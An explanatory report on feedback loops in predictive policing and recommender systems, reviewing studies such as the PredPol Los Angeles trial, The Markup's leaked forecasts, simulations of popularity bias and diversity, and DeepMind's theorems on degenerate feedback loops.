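Aggressive policing adds crimes to records based on arrests, but abusive policing may reduce the number of crimes recorded from residents' calls. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, minority neighbourhoods there made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected, according to another study in Isaac's thesis.

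### Simulating many possible cities

Nobody knows these effects exactly for a given city, so *FairSense* uses a range of values for each uncertain quantity. A developer describes how the system's decisions might change the world and which part of the world the system will then observe. For each combination of settings, the tool simulates many random histories until its estimate of the average unfairness is stable, aiming to be within 5% of the true value with 95% confidence. It then ranks the settings by how much they affect fairness over time.

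The framework covers both balancing loops, which pull a system back towards where it was, and reinforcing loops, which push it further away. Developers can also compare a fixed model with a retrained one to see how much of a disparity comes from retraining. This is useful before a department buys a system. But the results hold only under the simulation's assumptions. The tool's developers accept this because they want to find which factors matter, not predict what will happen in a particular city. The newer simulation of patrols in Baltimore has the same limit. For policing, the most important factor is how a patrol changes the number of recorded crimes, which can be measured only with data from real patrols.

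### The Los Angeles trial

The best experimental evidence on PredPol comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a human crime analyst independently drew up maps with 20 boxes, and officers received one of the two maps at random without knowing where it came from. Brantingham and colleagues later compared arrests on the 249 days when officers had the algorithm's map with arrests on the 261 days when they had the analyst's.

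The original purpose was to see whether the algorithm reduced crime. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% on the algorithm's days and by 3.5% on the analyst's, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. (A separate randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, which used a different system, found no significant change in property crime, according to Isaac.)

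Across whole divisions, the ethnic make-up of arrests was nearly the same on the analyst's days and the algorithm's. Among Black, Latino and white arrestees in Foothill, 11.5% were Black on the analyst's days and 10.8% on the algorithm's. The share was 14.9% on both kinds of day in North Hollywood, and 66.4% on the analyst's days and 67.3% on the algorithm's in Southwest. With the divisions pooled, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.70).

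But most of those arrests took place far from any box. The table shows the number of arrests inside the boxes, with the count for the analyst's days before the arrow and the count for the algorithm's days after it. The North Hollywood counts are adjusted for the smaller number of algorithm days there.

| Division | Black | Latino | White | Total | Arrests per 100 reported crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
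| Foothill | 2 → 9 | 23 → 37 | 8 → 15 | 33 → 61 | 14.9 → 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 9 → 15 | 19 → 31 | 6 → 11 | 34 → 57 | 7.0 → 5.6 |
| Southwest | 71 → 158 | 25 → 44 | 6 → 6 | 102 → 208 | 10.3 → 10.7 |

Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as many reported crimes and arrests per crime did not rise significantly in any division. The two maps covered different places, so the doubling does not mean that putting a box on a street doubles the arrests there.

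They again found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the arrests (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests, this is only weak evidence that there was none. When the three rows are pooled, the odds that an arrested person was Black were about 1.4 times as high in the algorithm's boxes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.1, so the trial is compatible with anything from a slight fall in those odds to a doubling.

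The trial measures the algorithm's effect on arrests relative to existing practice. Brantingham and colleagues say it cannot show whether the arrests on either kind of day were biased. If the analysts' maps already sent officers to over-policed streets, the trial would not detect a problem with an algorithm that did the same.

### Why random days cannot reveal a slow loop

A feedback loop operates through the recorded incidents. If patrols on the algorithm's days caused more incidents to be recorded, the algorithm would use those records to draw its next map, and the analyst might use them too. Each day's map was chosen at random only after this had happened, so the same accumulated history affected both kinds of day.

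If a loop made arrests in one neighbourhood grow by 1% a week, by the twentieth week they would be 22% higher on both the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Subtracting one from the other removes everything the days have in common, including this growth. Comparing days is therefore a good way to measure what a map does on the day officers receive it, but it misses anything that builds up through retraining.

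The trial was also short for this purpose. It lasted 172 days in Foothill, 167 in North Hollywood and 239 in Southwest, while according to Jabri the suggested window for the formula's data is 365 days. Forecasts throughout the trial would therefore have drawn partly on incidents from before it began. Officers followed the algorithm's map on only about half of the days. In addition, the forecasts used reported property crime, so an extra arrest for drug possession in a box would count in the trial's results but not enter the data for the next forecast.

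To detect a loop, researchers would have to assign whole divisions or cities to one method for several years and keep their records separate. They would also need a measure of crime that did not depend on the patrols, such as a survey of victims. With only three divisions, researchers would struggle to distinguish a loop from local changes in crime, even in a long experiment.

### A second look at the Los Angeles arrests

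Isaac reanalysed the trial and disputes its conclusion. He fairly points out that the algorithm forecast property crime, but the trial counted arrests of every kind. In the police department's arrest data for Foothill during the deployment, only 10.7% of arrests were for property crimes, while over 41% were for offences such as loitering and drug possession.

His main statistical result is less convincing. He converts the arrests in the boxes to rates per 100,000 residents of each group and finds that the rise for Black residents is statistically significant. The conversion doesn't change the relative size of the rise, because the same people lived in the division on both kinds of day, but it makes the amount of evidence look larger. For example, in a group of 5,000 people, 2 arrests become a rate of 40 and 9 become a rate of 180, so a test that treats these rates as counts is calculated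 as if there were 220 arrests instead of 11. His test of Black arrests gives a chi-squared value of 15.7, which is highly significant. The same test on the actual counts in the table gives about 1.3, which is far from significant.

Isaac also compared monthly arrest rates before and after each division adopted PredPol. This comparison has an advantage over the trial because it would show a gradual loop. He grouped each division's neighbourhoods into quarters by the amount of crime reported there before deployment. In the highest-crime quarter of Southwest, arrest rates rose by 38% for Black residents and 45% for Latino residents, while the rate for white residents fell. He reports rises for Black residents of 47.5% in Foothill and 55.5% in North Hollywood. The exact sizes of these two rises are doubtful, because the thesis gives the same monthly rates for both divisions, 427 before and 644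 after, which is a rise of 51%.

Even with correct figures, a before-and-after comparison would not show that PredPol caused the increase in arrests. Isaac has no similar divisions without the software to compare against, so he cannot separate its effect from a change in policing across Los Angeles. PredPol may have contributed to the increase, possibly through the feedback loop.

In another chapter of the thesis, Isaac looks for a different kind of feedback, in which officers alter crime reports to improve their statistics. The test is whether the final digits of property-crime counts are evenly distributed, since people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. Irregularity rose slightly in all three divisions during deployment, but chance could explain the increases. It also rose gradually in North Hollywood afterwards, but the statistical evidence for that was weak too. The test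 is better suited to large counts, and monthly figures for small reporting districts may contain many ones, twos and threes simply because few crimes occurred there.

### The leaked predictions

Researchers outside PredPol had no access to its real forecasts until reporters found them on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million of these predictions, made for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. The reporters matched each prediction to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

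The block groups that PredPol targeted most had higher proportions of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole, and those it targeted least had higher proportions of white residents. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in block groups that PredPol targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 jurisdictions, low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted areas.

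Because block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, a box in a mostly white block group might fall on white residents. The Markup checked this in 46 majority-white block groups where the population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 78% of them, the predictions clustered on the blocks where more Black and Latino people lived.

This is the strongest evidence of skewed targeting, since it comes from forecasts that the company actually delivered, but it doesn't show how much of the skew was an error. The company's chief executive told The Markup that an alternative version of the algorithm, designed to even out patrols between ethnic groups, would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". If poorer neighbourhoods do suffer more burglary, an accurate forecast would also send more patrols there. Testing this requires a measure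 of crime that doesn't come from police files, which the leaked data don't include. The main comparison adds up each area's predictions over the whole period, so it cannot show whether the skew was growing, as it would in a runaway loop.

In arrest data that The Markup obtained from 11 departments, arrest rates in the areas PredPol targeted were about the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. This comparison covers the same places over time, while the Los Angeles comparison was between boxes on two different maps. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the doubling in Los Angeles had more to do with where the algorithm put its boxes than with how officers responded to them.

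Officers may have ignored many predictions. Only one department gave The Markup more than a few days of records on when police responded to predictions, and those records were too sparse to trust. Isaac reports that officers in Burbank, California, felt that the software often sent them to obvious places, such as sports stadiums and shopping centres, or to a nearby police station. A feedback loop requires the forecasts to change where officers go, and nobody has shown that they did in many of these departments.

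### What a patrol box adds to the record

Jabri comes closest to measuring a link in the loop. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. On 20 November 2019, its police added residential and commercial burglary to the list of crimes used to generate their daytime boxes. PredPol kept computing the old boxes but no longer sent them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare old-style boxes that officers had been told to patrol with those that were not sent to them, while allowing for each place's usual level of crime and its recent incidents.

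Sending a box to the police reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30% of the average of 9.3. Crime did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes, since the total for each box and its eight neighbours also fell. Among minor offences, traffic incidents rose by about 0.8 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 1.7, though this rise was only marginally significant. Reports of gunfire rose by an estimated 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes. That is larger than the average for the boxes, so the size of the estimate deserves little confidence, but a rise is plausible because an officer nearby can hear shots.

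In these results, the feedback depends on the type of crime. When patrols mainly deter crime, a patrolled box records fewer incidents, its forecast falls, and the program sends officers elsewhere, which is a balancing loop. When patrols mainly discover crime, the box records more incidents and the program sends officers back. Jabri concludes that the main concern is offences that leave officers more discretion, and notes that this jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents in its forecasts. It did use gunfire reports, but serious crime fell by about five times as much as those reports rose, so a patrol probably lowered the total count used in the next forecast.

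The pattern of boxes partly fits this. Between May 2019 and March 2020, 1,924 places appeared as old-style daytime boxes. Nearly half appeared on fewer than six days, and 83% on thirty days or fewer, so the algorithm had not simply kept choosing the same set of streets. But about 120 places appeared on more than a hundred days, and the distribution alone does not explain why. Those places may have had the most crime, or people there may have reported crime most reliably.

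A balancing loop can also leave a place with too few patrols. When patrols prevent burglaries in a box, its record looks like that of a place that never had many, so the program may withdraw the officers who were preventing them. Burglary may then return before the forecast corrects itself.

Jabri also found that arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell when a place became a box, while arrests of Black people showed no comparable fall. The gap was statistically significant when the analysis included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019) but only marginal in the boxes alone (p = 0.085). Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise. So patrols can widen a racial disparity in arrests on the same day, even where the loop through recorded crime is balancing.

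The study has no data on where officers actually went, so it measures the effect of telling them to patrol a box. It tracks that effect for one shift at a time, so it shows how a patrol changes the record but not how those changes affect later forecasts. The complete cycle, in which a police department's retrained software allocates patrols less and less in line with true crime rates, remains unmeasured.

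### The position in 2026

Several departments stopped using PredPol without waiting for such a measurement. Los Angeles dropped it in the spring of 2020, and that June Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Oakland's city council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021, so the best-known simulation, which was set in Oakland, has never been tested against real use there.

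PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company that makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and acquired some of its technology. SoundThinking already had its own place-based product, ResourceRouter, which descends from HunchLab, an earlier rival of PredPol, and gives officers areas to patrol on each shift. In Britain, Amnesty International reported in 2025 that 32 police forces had used some form of geographic crime prediction. Place-based forecasting has therefore outlasted its best-known vendor. Findings about PredPol do not necessarily apply to tools that use different inputs and rules for choosing areas.

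Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited one kind of predictive policing, the use of AI systems to assess or predict, solely from profiling or an assessment of personality traits, the risk that a particular person will commit a crime. A system that also uses other relevant information about the person's conduct may fall outside the ban. The article also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

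Article 5's ban generally does not cover forecasts about places. According to the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, such systems do not, in principle, assess a specific individual, though the ban could still apply to one that used a person's address to give that person a risk score. Article 5 therefore allows a program like PredPol to rank streets by past crime, and it has no separate rule for a program that learns from arrests made by patrols it directed. Police who use such a program must still comply with data-protection and anti-discrimination law.

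## How recommenders learn only about what they have shown

A city can survey victims to find out which crimes its patrols missed. A video platform usually has no such check, because its records cannot tell whether a user would have clicked on a video she never saw. Researchers therefore study the loop in recommenders mostly with simulated users, whose tastes they set themselves. If those tastes never change, any gap that opens between what users like and what they click on must come from somewhere else. (Recommendations may also change what real users want, which is a separate effect.)

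### Two equally good videos

Suppose a platform adds two videos, X and Y, and 20% of the people who see either one will click on it. The platform first shows each video to 50 users, and by luck X gets 12 clicks and Y gets 8. It then ranks the two by total clicks. Each day, all 1,000 visitors see the top video, but only 400 scroll down to the second, so X gets about 200 clicks a day and Y about 80. After a week X has 1,412 clicks and Y has 568, and X's share of the clicks has risen from 60% to 71%. A one-click lead would have had much the same effect, and if Y had got the 12 clicks in the trial and X the 8, Y would now have the 71% share.

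X's share stops growing at about that point because some visitors still see Y. If the page had room for only one video, Y would get no more clicks.

| One day's visitors | Video X | Video Y |
|---|---|---|
| Saw it and clicked | 200 | 80 |
| Saw it and did not click | 800 | 320 |
| Never saw it | 0 | 600 |
| Clicks per visitor | 20% | 8% |
| Clicks per person who saw it | 20% | 20% |

The platform knows how many people visited and how many clicked, but often not who looked at what. It can then compute only the clicks per visitor, which mix two quantities:

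P(click) = P(seen) × P(click | seen)

Of 1,000 visitors, 40% saw video Y, and 20% of those liked it and clicked, so its click rate is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A video that every visitor saw but only 8% liked would have the same click rate. A missing click is therefore ambiguous. Of the 920 visitors who did not click on Y, 320 saw it and passed it over, while 600 (65%) never saw it. A model that treats all 920 as people who disliked Y will underestimate its appeal by a factor of 2.5, and the platform will keep listing it second.

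Recommenders can fill some of these gaps with other people's records. In collaborative filtering, the platform predicts a user's interest in an item from the behaviour of users with similar histories. A common version, matrix factorization, gives each user a short list of numbers for tastes and each item a matching list for traits. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to predict the user's interest. So the platform can learn about a video without showing it to everyone, as long as enough people with varied tastes see it.

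The method fails when the lists are too short to describe what people like. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, work through the extreme case of one number per user and one per item. The predicted interest is the user's number times the item's number, so the items rank in the same order for every user, and everyone gets the same recommendations. Longer lists make the recommendations more personal, but a user with unusual tastes may still get what the majority likes.

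### Retraining on simulated users

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018). They use "algorithmic confounding" to mean the error in the example above, where a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it.

Each simulated user would get a fixed benefit, or utility, from each item, and she already knows 98% of that value on average. At every step, the platform adds ten new items and each user picks one item she has not had before. She picks the item with the highest known utility × rank^(−0.8), where rank is the item's place in her list of recommendations. She therefore picks the tenth item over the first only if its known utility is at least about 6.3 times as high.

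Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommendation methods with two extremes. The ordinary methods recommended the most popular items, items whose attributes matched the user's past choices, items chosen by people in the user's social network, or items selected by matrix factorization. The extremes were a random recommender, which listed items in random order, and an ideal one, which ranked them by the user's true utility. Each method ran for 100 steps under each of two training schedules. The platform either trained it once, after 50 start-up steps, or trained it after 10 and retrained it at each of the remaining 90.

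Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users' choices were with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users picked divided by the number that either picked. If two users have picked 50 items each and share 20 of them, the index is 20/80, or 0.25. People with the same tastes should end up with some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the index that the same users had under the ideal recommender.

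When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When they were retrained repeatedly, every method except random recommendation made users more similar than the ideal recommender did. This excess similarity grew with each round, without a matching gain in utility, both among users with similar tastes and among pairs drawn at random. Among the random pairs, recommending by popularity had the largest effect and matching attributes had the smallest.

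However, some of the difference that Chaney and colleagues attribute to retraining could come from two other ways the schedules differ. The recommender trained once learned from 50 steps of choices that no algorithm had influenced, while the one trained repeatedly started with only 10. The recommender trained once could also offer only items that existed when it was trained, so its influence may have faded as users consumed the best of them.

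For every algorithm, users who got less utility than under the ideal recommender tended to be those whose choices had become too similar to their nearest neighbour's. The similarity may not have caused the losses, because a model that describes a user badly could both give her poor recommendations and group her with someone else. The simulation may also understate how much recommenders help people, because its users already know 98% of an item's value and have little left to discover.

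### Why old logs favour old recommenders

Testing a new recommender on held-back clicks has the same flaw as testing patrol forecasts or lending models on held-back records. The test favors models that agree with the old ranking. In a week of clicks on the two videos, 71% are on X, so a model that recommends X to everyone matches 71% of the held-back clicks and one that recommends Y matches 29%, even though users would like the two equally.

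Chaney and colleagues conclude that, in general, such tests favour systems similar to the one running when the data were collected. Their main example is MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers, whose public datasets are among the most widely used in the field. MovieLens recommends films by collaborative filtering, so new collaborative filters are likely to do well on its data. Methods that take account of popularity should do well on data from Douban, a service with popularity features. A researcher could, deliberately or not, pick a dataset that favours a new model. Chaney and colleagues urge platforms to record what they recommended alongside what users did, which would also allow analysts to reweight the clicks by selection probability.

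### Popularity bias

In most catalogues a few items get a large part of the attention, and a recommender has popularity bias if it favours those items more than users' tastes justify. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) tested whether the feedback loop makes this bias worse. They started from a MovieLens dataset with about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users and simulated 20 rounds of recommendations. In each round they trained a recommender, simulated users picking films from their recommendation lists, favouring those ranked higher, and added an estimated rating for each pick to the data.

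They tried three methods: recommending the most popular films the user had not yet rated, recommending what similar users had rated, and BPR, a form of matrix factorization that learns to rank a user's items above the rest. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list fell. BPR started with a fairly wide selection and changed the most.

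Mansoury and colleagues also give a formula for the loop. Let P be the average popularity of the films in the data, θ the amount by which recommended films exceed it, D the number of ratings, and K the number that users add in a round. The new average is

P + Kθ / (D + K)

If the average is 1,000, recommended films average 1,500, and users add 6,000 ratings to a million, the average rises by about 3. The formula shows how slowly new ratings shift a large archive, but it does not prove that popularity bias grows, because it assumes that θ is positive. Even then, the next round's recommendations will be more popular than the last only if θ does not shrink by more than the average has risen. The evidence for amplification is therefore the simulation, in which users picked only from their recommendations. It had no comparison group of users choosing for themselves.

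The dataset also gives users' sex, and men had supplied about three-quarters of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in women's profiles moved towards that of the whole population, which men's ratings dominated. Women's profiles also moved further from their starting point than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues note that only the record of users' tastes changed, which leaves the recommender with a less accurate description of what these women like.

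Other processes can produce the same pattern. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes conformity bias, in which users copy the majority and make the data even more lopsided. Accurate recommendations can also concentrate choices. In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, a recommender with perfect knowledge of users' tastes concentrated choices on a few items at first, because it offered the best ones before the rest.

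### The same item as a hit and a failure

If early luck decides which items the platform shows, running the same platform twice should produce different hits. Burghardt and Lerman tested this with 4,000 simulated users and 200 items. At each step, the platform offers every user one item she has not been offered before, records whether she takes it, and retrains. The initial data cover 0.1% of the 800,000 possible user-item pairs, an average of four observations per item. More than 80% of users start with no record.

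When the platform always offered the item with the highest predicted interest, an item's popularity varied widely between runs and became a poorer guide to what users wanted. Both problems grew as users more often chose items for reasons unrelated to the items' qualities, such as chance. Burghardt and Lerman normally drew new user tastes for each run, which would by itself make an item's popularity vary, but they report that keeping tastes fixed made no significant difference.

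The model's predictions also improved slowly, because the platform kept collecting data on items it already rated highly. When the platform sometimes offered a random item instead, a form of exploration, the predictions improved much faster and users accepted more of its recommendations overall.

For the owner of a video or a product, this instability may matter more than the average concentration. Averages over many simulation runs would show X and Y as equally successful, even if one or the other failed in every run.

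### Diversity for one person and for everyone

Recommendations can make each person's choices more varied while making the whole market less varied. Suppose three customers each make nine purchases. Each buys her favourite product seven times and two others once each, and no two customers buy the same product. A recommender then leads all three to buy the three best-sellers, three times each. Each customer's purchases are now spread evenly across three products, but the other six products no longer have any buyers.

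The Gini coefficient measures both changes. It is 0 when the spread is even and approaches 1 when one item accounts for everything. Each customer's Gini falls from 0.44 to 0, while the collective Gini, for total sales across the nine products, rises from 0.44 to 0.67.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, an October 2025 preprint by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, concluded that the feedback loop in online shopping broadens what each person buys while concentrating demand on a few popular items. The study simulated 2,191 Amazon customers for two years and varied the adoption rate, the probability that a customer picks from the recommended list rather than choosing independently. By the end, the average individual Gini, which measures how concentrated each customer's purchases are, was lower at higher adoption rates. It was about 11% to 35% lower with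 full adoption than with none, depending on the algorithm. Collective diversity generally fell as adoption rose.

Four months later the same group argued instead, in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion, because individual diversity falls over time whatever the adoption rate.

The newer study uses two sets of real records. One contains Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020, with 1,021 customers and 1,448 items after filtering. The items appear to be product categories, such as coffee, rather than single products. The other contains listening histories from the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008, with 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. Barlacchi and colleagues trained and tested the recommender on the first six months of each set, then simulated 24 months, retraining it at the end of each month. On any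 day, each simulated user makes as many choices as the real user made on that date. They tested eight algorithms at adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with five runs of each.

The largest effect was on collective diversity at Amazon. With SpectralCF, an algorithm that looks for broad patterns in the network of customers and items, the collective Gini after 24 months was 0.71 if nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 if everyone did. Sales spread evenly over 420 of the 1,448 categories, with none in the rest, would give a Gini of 0.71. Sales spread evenly over only 72 would give 0.95. In a sample of categories, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while every other category sold less, including electrical outlets, which sold 86% less.

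Whether individual diversity rose or fell depended on the comparison. At the end of the 24 months, Last.fm listeners who followed more recommendations had clearly lower individual Ginis, and so did Amazon customers with some of the algorithms, though by less. The 2025 preprint found a difference in the same direction. But when Barlacchi and colleagues tracked each adoption rate month by month, the average individual Gini rose throughout on both datasets. A higher adoption rate lowered the starting point but did not change the upward trend.

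### How much of the fall the recommender explains

Individual diversity fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows a recommendation and the recommender cannot have caused the fall. The recommender's contribution at any other adoption rate is therefore the fall at that rate minus the fall at zero. For example, if the individual Gini rose from 0.50 to 0.60 with no adoption and from 0.40 to 0.50 with high adoption, the recommender would explain none of the rise, though it would have made people's choices more even by 0.10 throughout. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the trajectories as similar at all adoption rates, so by this measure the recommender explains little or none of the fall in individual diversity.

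The simulated users' own behaviour explains part of it. When they ignore the recommender, they choose from a set of candidates made up of the items most popular with everyone (40%), the items they have chosen most (40%) and items they have never tried (20%). The simulation updates these popularity counts every month. Users also give more weight to popular items as their own consumption becomes more uneven. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore built a feedback loop into the users that would run even on a site with no recommender.

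The way they measure diversity probably explains more. The individual Gini covers only the items a user has already consumed, and that history grows as the simulation runs. Suppose a customer alternates between buying coffee and buying something she has never bought before. After 10 purchases, she has bought coffee five times and five other items once each, and her Gini is 0.33. After 100 purchases, she has bought coffee 50 times and 50 other items once each, and her Gini is 0.48. The measure shows her diversity falling even though her habits have not changed.

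At full adoption, users never choose for themselves, so their built-in habits cannot explain the rise in those runs. The recommender might cause it by offering people more of what they have already had, or the growing histories might be enough to cause it. Similar slopes at zero and full adoption could come from two different causes with effects of about the same size, but a shared cause, such as the measure, is a simpler explanation.

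The comparison between adoption rates in the same month is therefore more informative about the recommender than the trend over time. It works like a controlled experiment because the simulated users differ only in how often they follow recommendations, while the trend is a before-and-after comparison. By the study's own measure, simulated listeners on Last.fm consumed more evenly with a recommender than without one, even after two years, so calling the gain in individual diversity illusory goes too far.

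But consumption can become more even without more exploration. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, the number of listeners per artist hardly changed, so people had mostly redistributed their listening among artists they already knew. The 2025 preprint found something similar with one of its algorithms on Amazon, where niche categories gained sales but few new buyers.

The same subtraction leaves a large effect on collective diversity on Amazon. The collective Gini was 0.24 higher at full adoption than at zero adoption with SpectralCF, and the monthly curves had different slopes at different adoption rates. But even the runs at zero adoption don't show how people would shop without recommenders, because the simulation learned its users' habits from real Amazon customers, who were already receiving recommendations.

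### Why algorithms and datasets differ

Much of the difference between algorithms existed before the loop began. Barlacchi and colleagues measured the share of items that each algorithm recommended to anyone during the initial test. On Amazon, SpectralCF covered 1.7% of the categories, or about 25, while DCN-V2 covered 4% and BPR covered 7%. The other five algorithms covered between 39% and 71%. The three with narrow coverage had the sharpest rise in collective Gini as adoption increased, and they more than doubled the average similarity between customers between no adoption and full adoption.

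If a platform offers everyone the same 25 categories and everyone follows its advice, sales will concentrate in those categories even without retraining. Barlacchi and colleagues retrained the model in every run, so their results cannot separate the effect of the feedback loop from that of a narrow recommender. A second set of runs with a model trained only once, as in the study by Chaney and colleagues, would separate them. In the Amazon runs with high adoption, concentration rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Retraining may have contributed to that, but a fixed narrow list would produce the same curve, because its items would come to dominate the sales record.

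An algorithm can be accurate without having narrow coverage. SGL had the widest coverage on Amazon and was also the most accurate by two of the study's three measures, with SpectralCF well behind it. ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends items often bought with those a customer already has, also sent some demand to mid-ranking and niche categories.

The effects on Last.fm were milder. Similarity between users rose by at most 15% from no adoption to full adoption, and with ItemKNN it fell slightly. The dataset has about 25 artists per listener, while the Amazon data have 1.4 categories per customer, so two listeners are much less likely to end up with the same artists. Even DCN-V2, which covered only 7% of the artists, included more than 600. People also play the same music repeatedly. The top artists on Last.fm gained plays almost entirely from their existing listeners, whereas the top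 categories on Amazon gained new buyers.

Almost everybody buys coffee or vitamins at some point, so customers can converge on a category without buying the same product. The simulation measures concentration only among categories, so it does not show whether concentration among individual products or sellers on Amazon is higher or lower.

Even for Amazon alone, the drop in individual Gini with adoption was substantial in the group's 2025 study and mild in its 2026 study. Between the studies, the group changed the selection of customers, some of the algorithms, and the retraining data, which went from the latest four months to as much as a year plus the initial records. Barlacchi and colleagues had noted in the preprint that retraining frequency probably affects the outcome. The preprint also contains a clear case of narrow coverage, in which an algorithm called LightGCN, at full adoption,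 recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and each customer's list had 20 places.

### Recommenders built on language models

A language model has information from outside the platform about books or films, so in principle it could recommend an item that no user has clicked on yet. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that off-the-shelf language models often have less popularity bias than traditional recommenders but can also amplify it. Little of this research covers repeated retraining. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) notes that earlier work on recommenders that generate their suggestions had focused on accuracy and efficiency and had not studied how feedback loops affect diversity.

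*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) ran such a loop for five periods on films from MovieLens, books from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. It compared three uses of a language model: inventing extra user choices to fill out the training data for new items, writing profiles of users and items, and producing the recommendations itself.

In the first period, the systems with invented choices and written profiles recommended more popular items than users had actually consumed, on all three datasets. The system in which the language model chose the items did not, and on some data it recommended slightly less popular ones. But between 4% (films) and 13% (businesses) of the items it recommended did not exist, and Park and colleagues suggest that these may account for some of its apparent diversity. Across all the systems, recommendations generally became more skewed towards popular items over time.

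The profiles had many errors, and retraining did not remove them. On MovieLens, which records users' occupations, the language model got about 93% of them wrong, often labeling people as film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the data. The error rate stayed above 93% in later periods. Nothing in the loop could correct it, because users' film choices do not reveal their occupations.

Park and colleagues also report that users split into two increasingly separate groups. In the system that let the language model choose, the distance between the groups in the model's internal representation grew from 3.73 to 9.29 on MovieLens. Some growth was likely even without a systematic effect, because they defined the groups by how users clustered in the final period and then traced those groups back through earlier periods. But the same procedure showed much weaker separation or none in LightGCN,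 so the method alone probably does not explain the result.

In these runs, every recommendation counts as consumed by the user, an adoption rate of 1. Park and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not a realistic deployment. The runs used GPT-4o and a small open model, OPT-6.7B, both much less capable than the language models of 2026, so the rate of invented items in particular may be out of date.

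## When recommendations change what users want

A user who watches recommended woodworking videos every evening may grow to love woodworking or tire of it. Either way, the recommender has changed her taste as well as the record of it. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied when repeated recommendations push a user's interests to an extreme. The stricter meaning of "degenerate" comes from their work.

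### Interest as a number that moves

In the click model that Jiang and colleagues simulate, a user's interest in item a at step t is a number μ_t(a), which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. When the platform shows her the item, she clicks with probability

σ(μ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

A user whose interest in an item is 0 has a 50% chance of clicking on it. The chance is 73% at an interest of 1 and 99.3% at an interest of 5. Her interest rises by a small step δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she sees the item but doesn't click. Her interest in items the platform doesn't show her stays the same.

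The average change after one showing is therefore δ(2σ(μ) − 1). When δ is positive, this change is positive for an item the user likes and negative for one she dislikes, so both feelings tend to grow stronger. If δ is 0.01 and her interest changes by the average amount at each showing, it rises from 1 to 5 in about 490 showings.

Jiang and colleagues use this set-up to separate two terms that people often use interchangeably. They define an "echo chamber" as the effect of repeated exposure on the user's own interest, whether it strengthens a liking or a dislike, and a "filter bubble" as only the recommender's selection of limited content. A simulation with fixed tastes can therefore produce a filter bubble but not an echo chamber.

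They measure how far a user's interests have moved by the square root of the sum of the squared changes in her interest in each item, written ‖μ_t − μ_0‖. Her interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, this distance eventually exceeds any given bound, even if it later shrinks again (lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞). They are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, it eventually exceeds any given bound and stays above it (lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞). Because the distance covers all items, her interests can be degenerate even if her interest in only one item changes without bound.

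### Two theorems about a single item

Both theorems concern one item that the platform shows infinitely many times. Let F(μ, x) be the probability that the next change in interest is x or less, given a current interest of μ.

Theorem 1 assumes that F is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, and that there is some threshold μ° with

- F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ°
- F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°

Interest in the item is then weakly degenerate. The first condition means that interest always has some chance of rising when it is at or above the threshold. The second, combined with continuity, means that it always has some chance of falling when it is at or below the threshold. Continuity also keeps these chances, and the size of the steps, from getting arbitrarily close to zero within any fixed range. A long enough run of steps in one direction will therefore carry interest out of the range. Such a run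 may be extremely unlikely, but it eventually occurs because there are unlimited opportunities for it.

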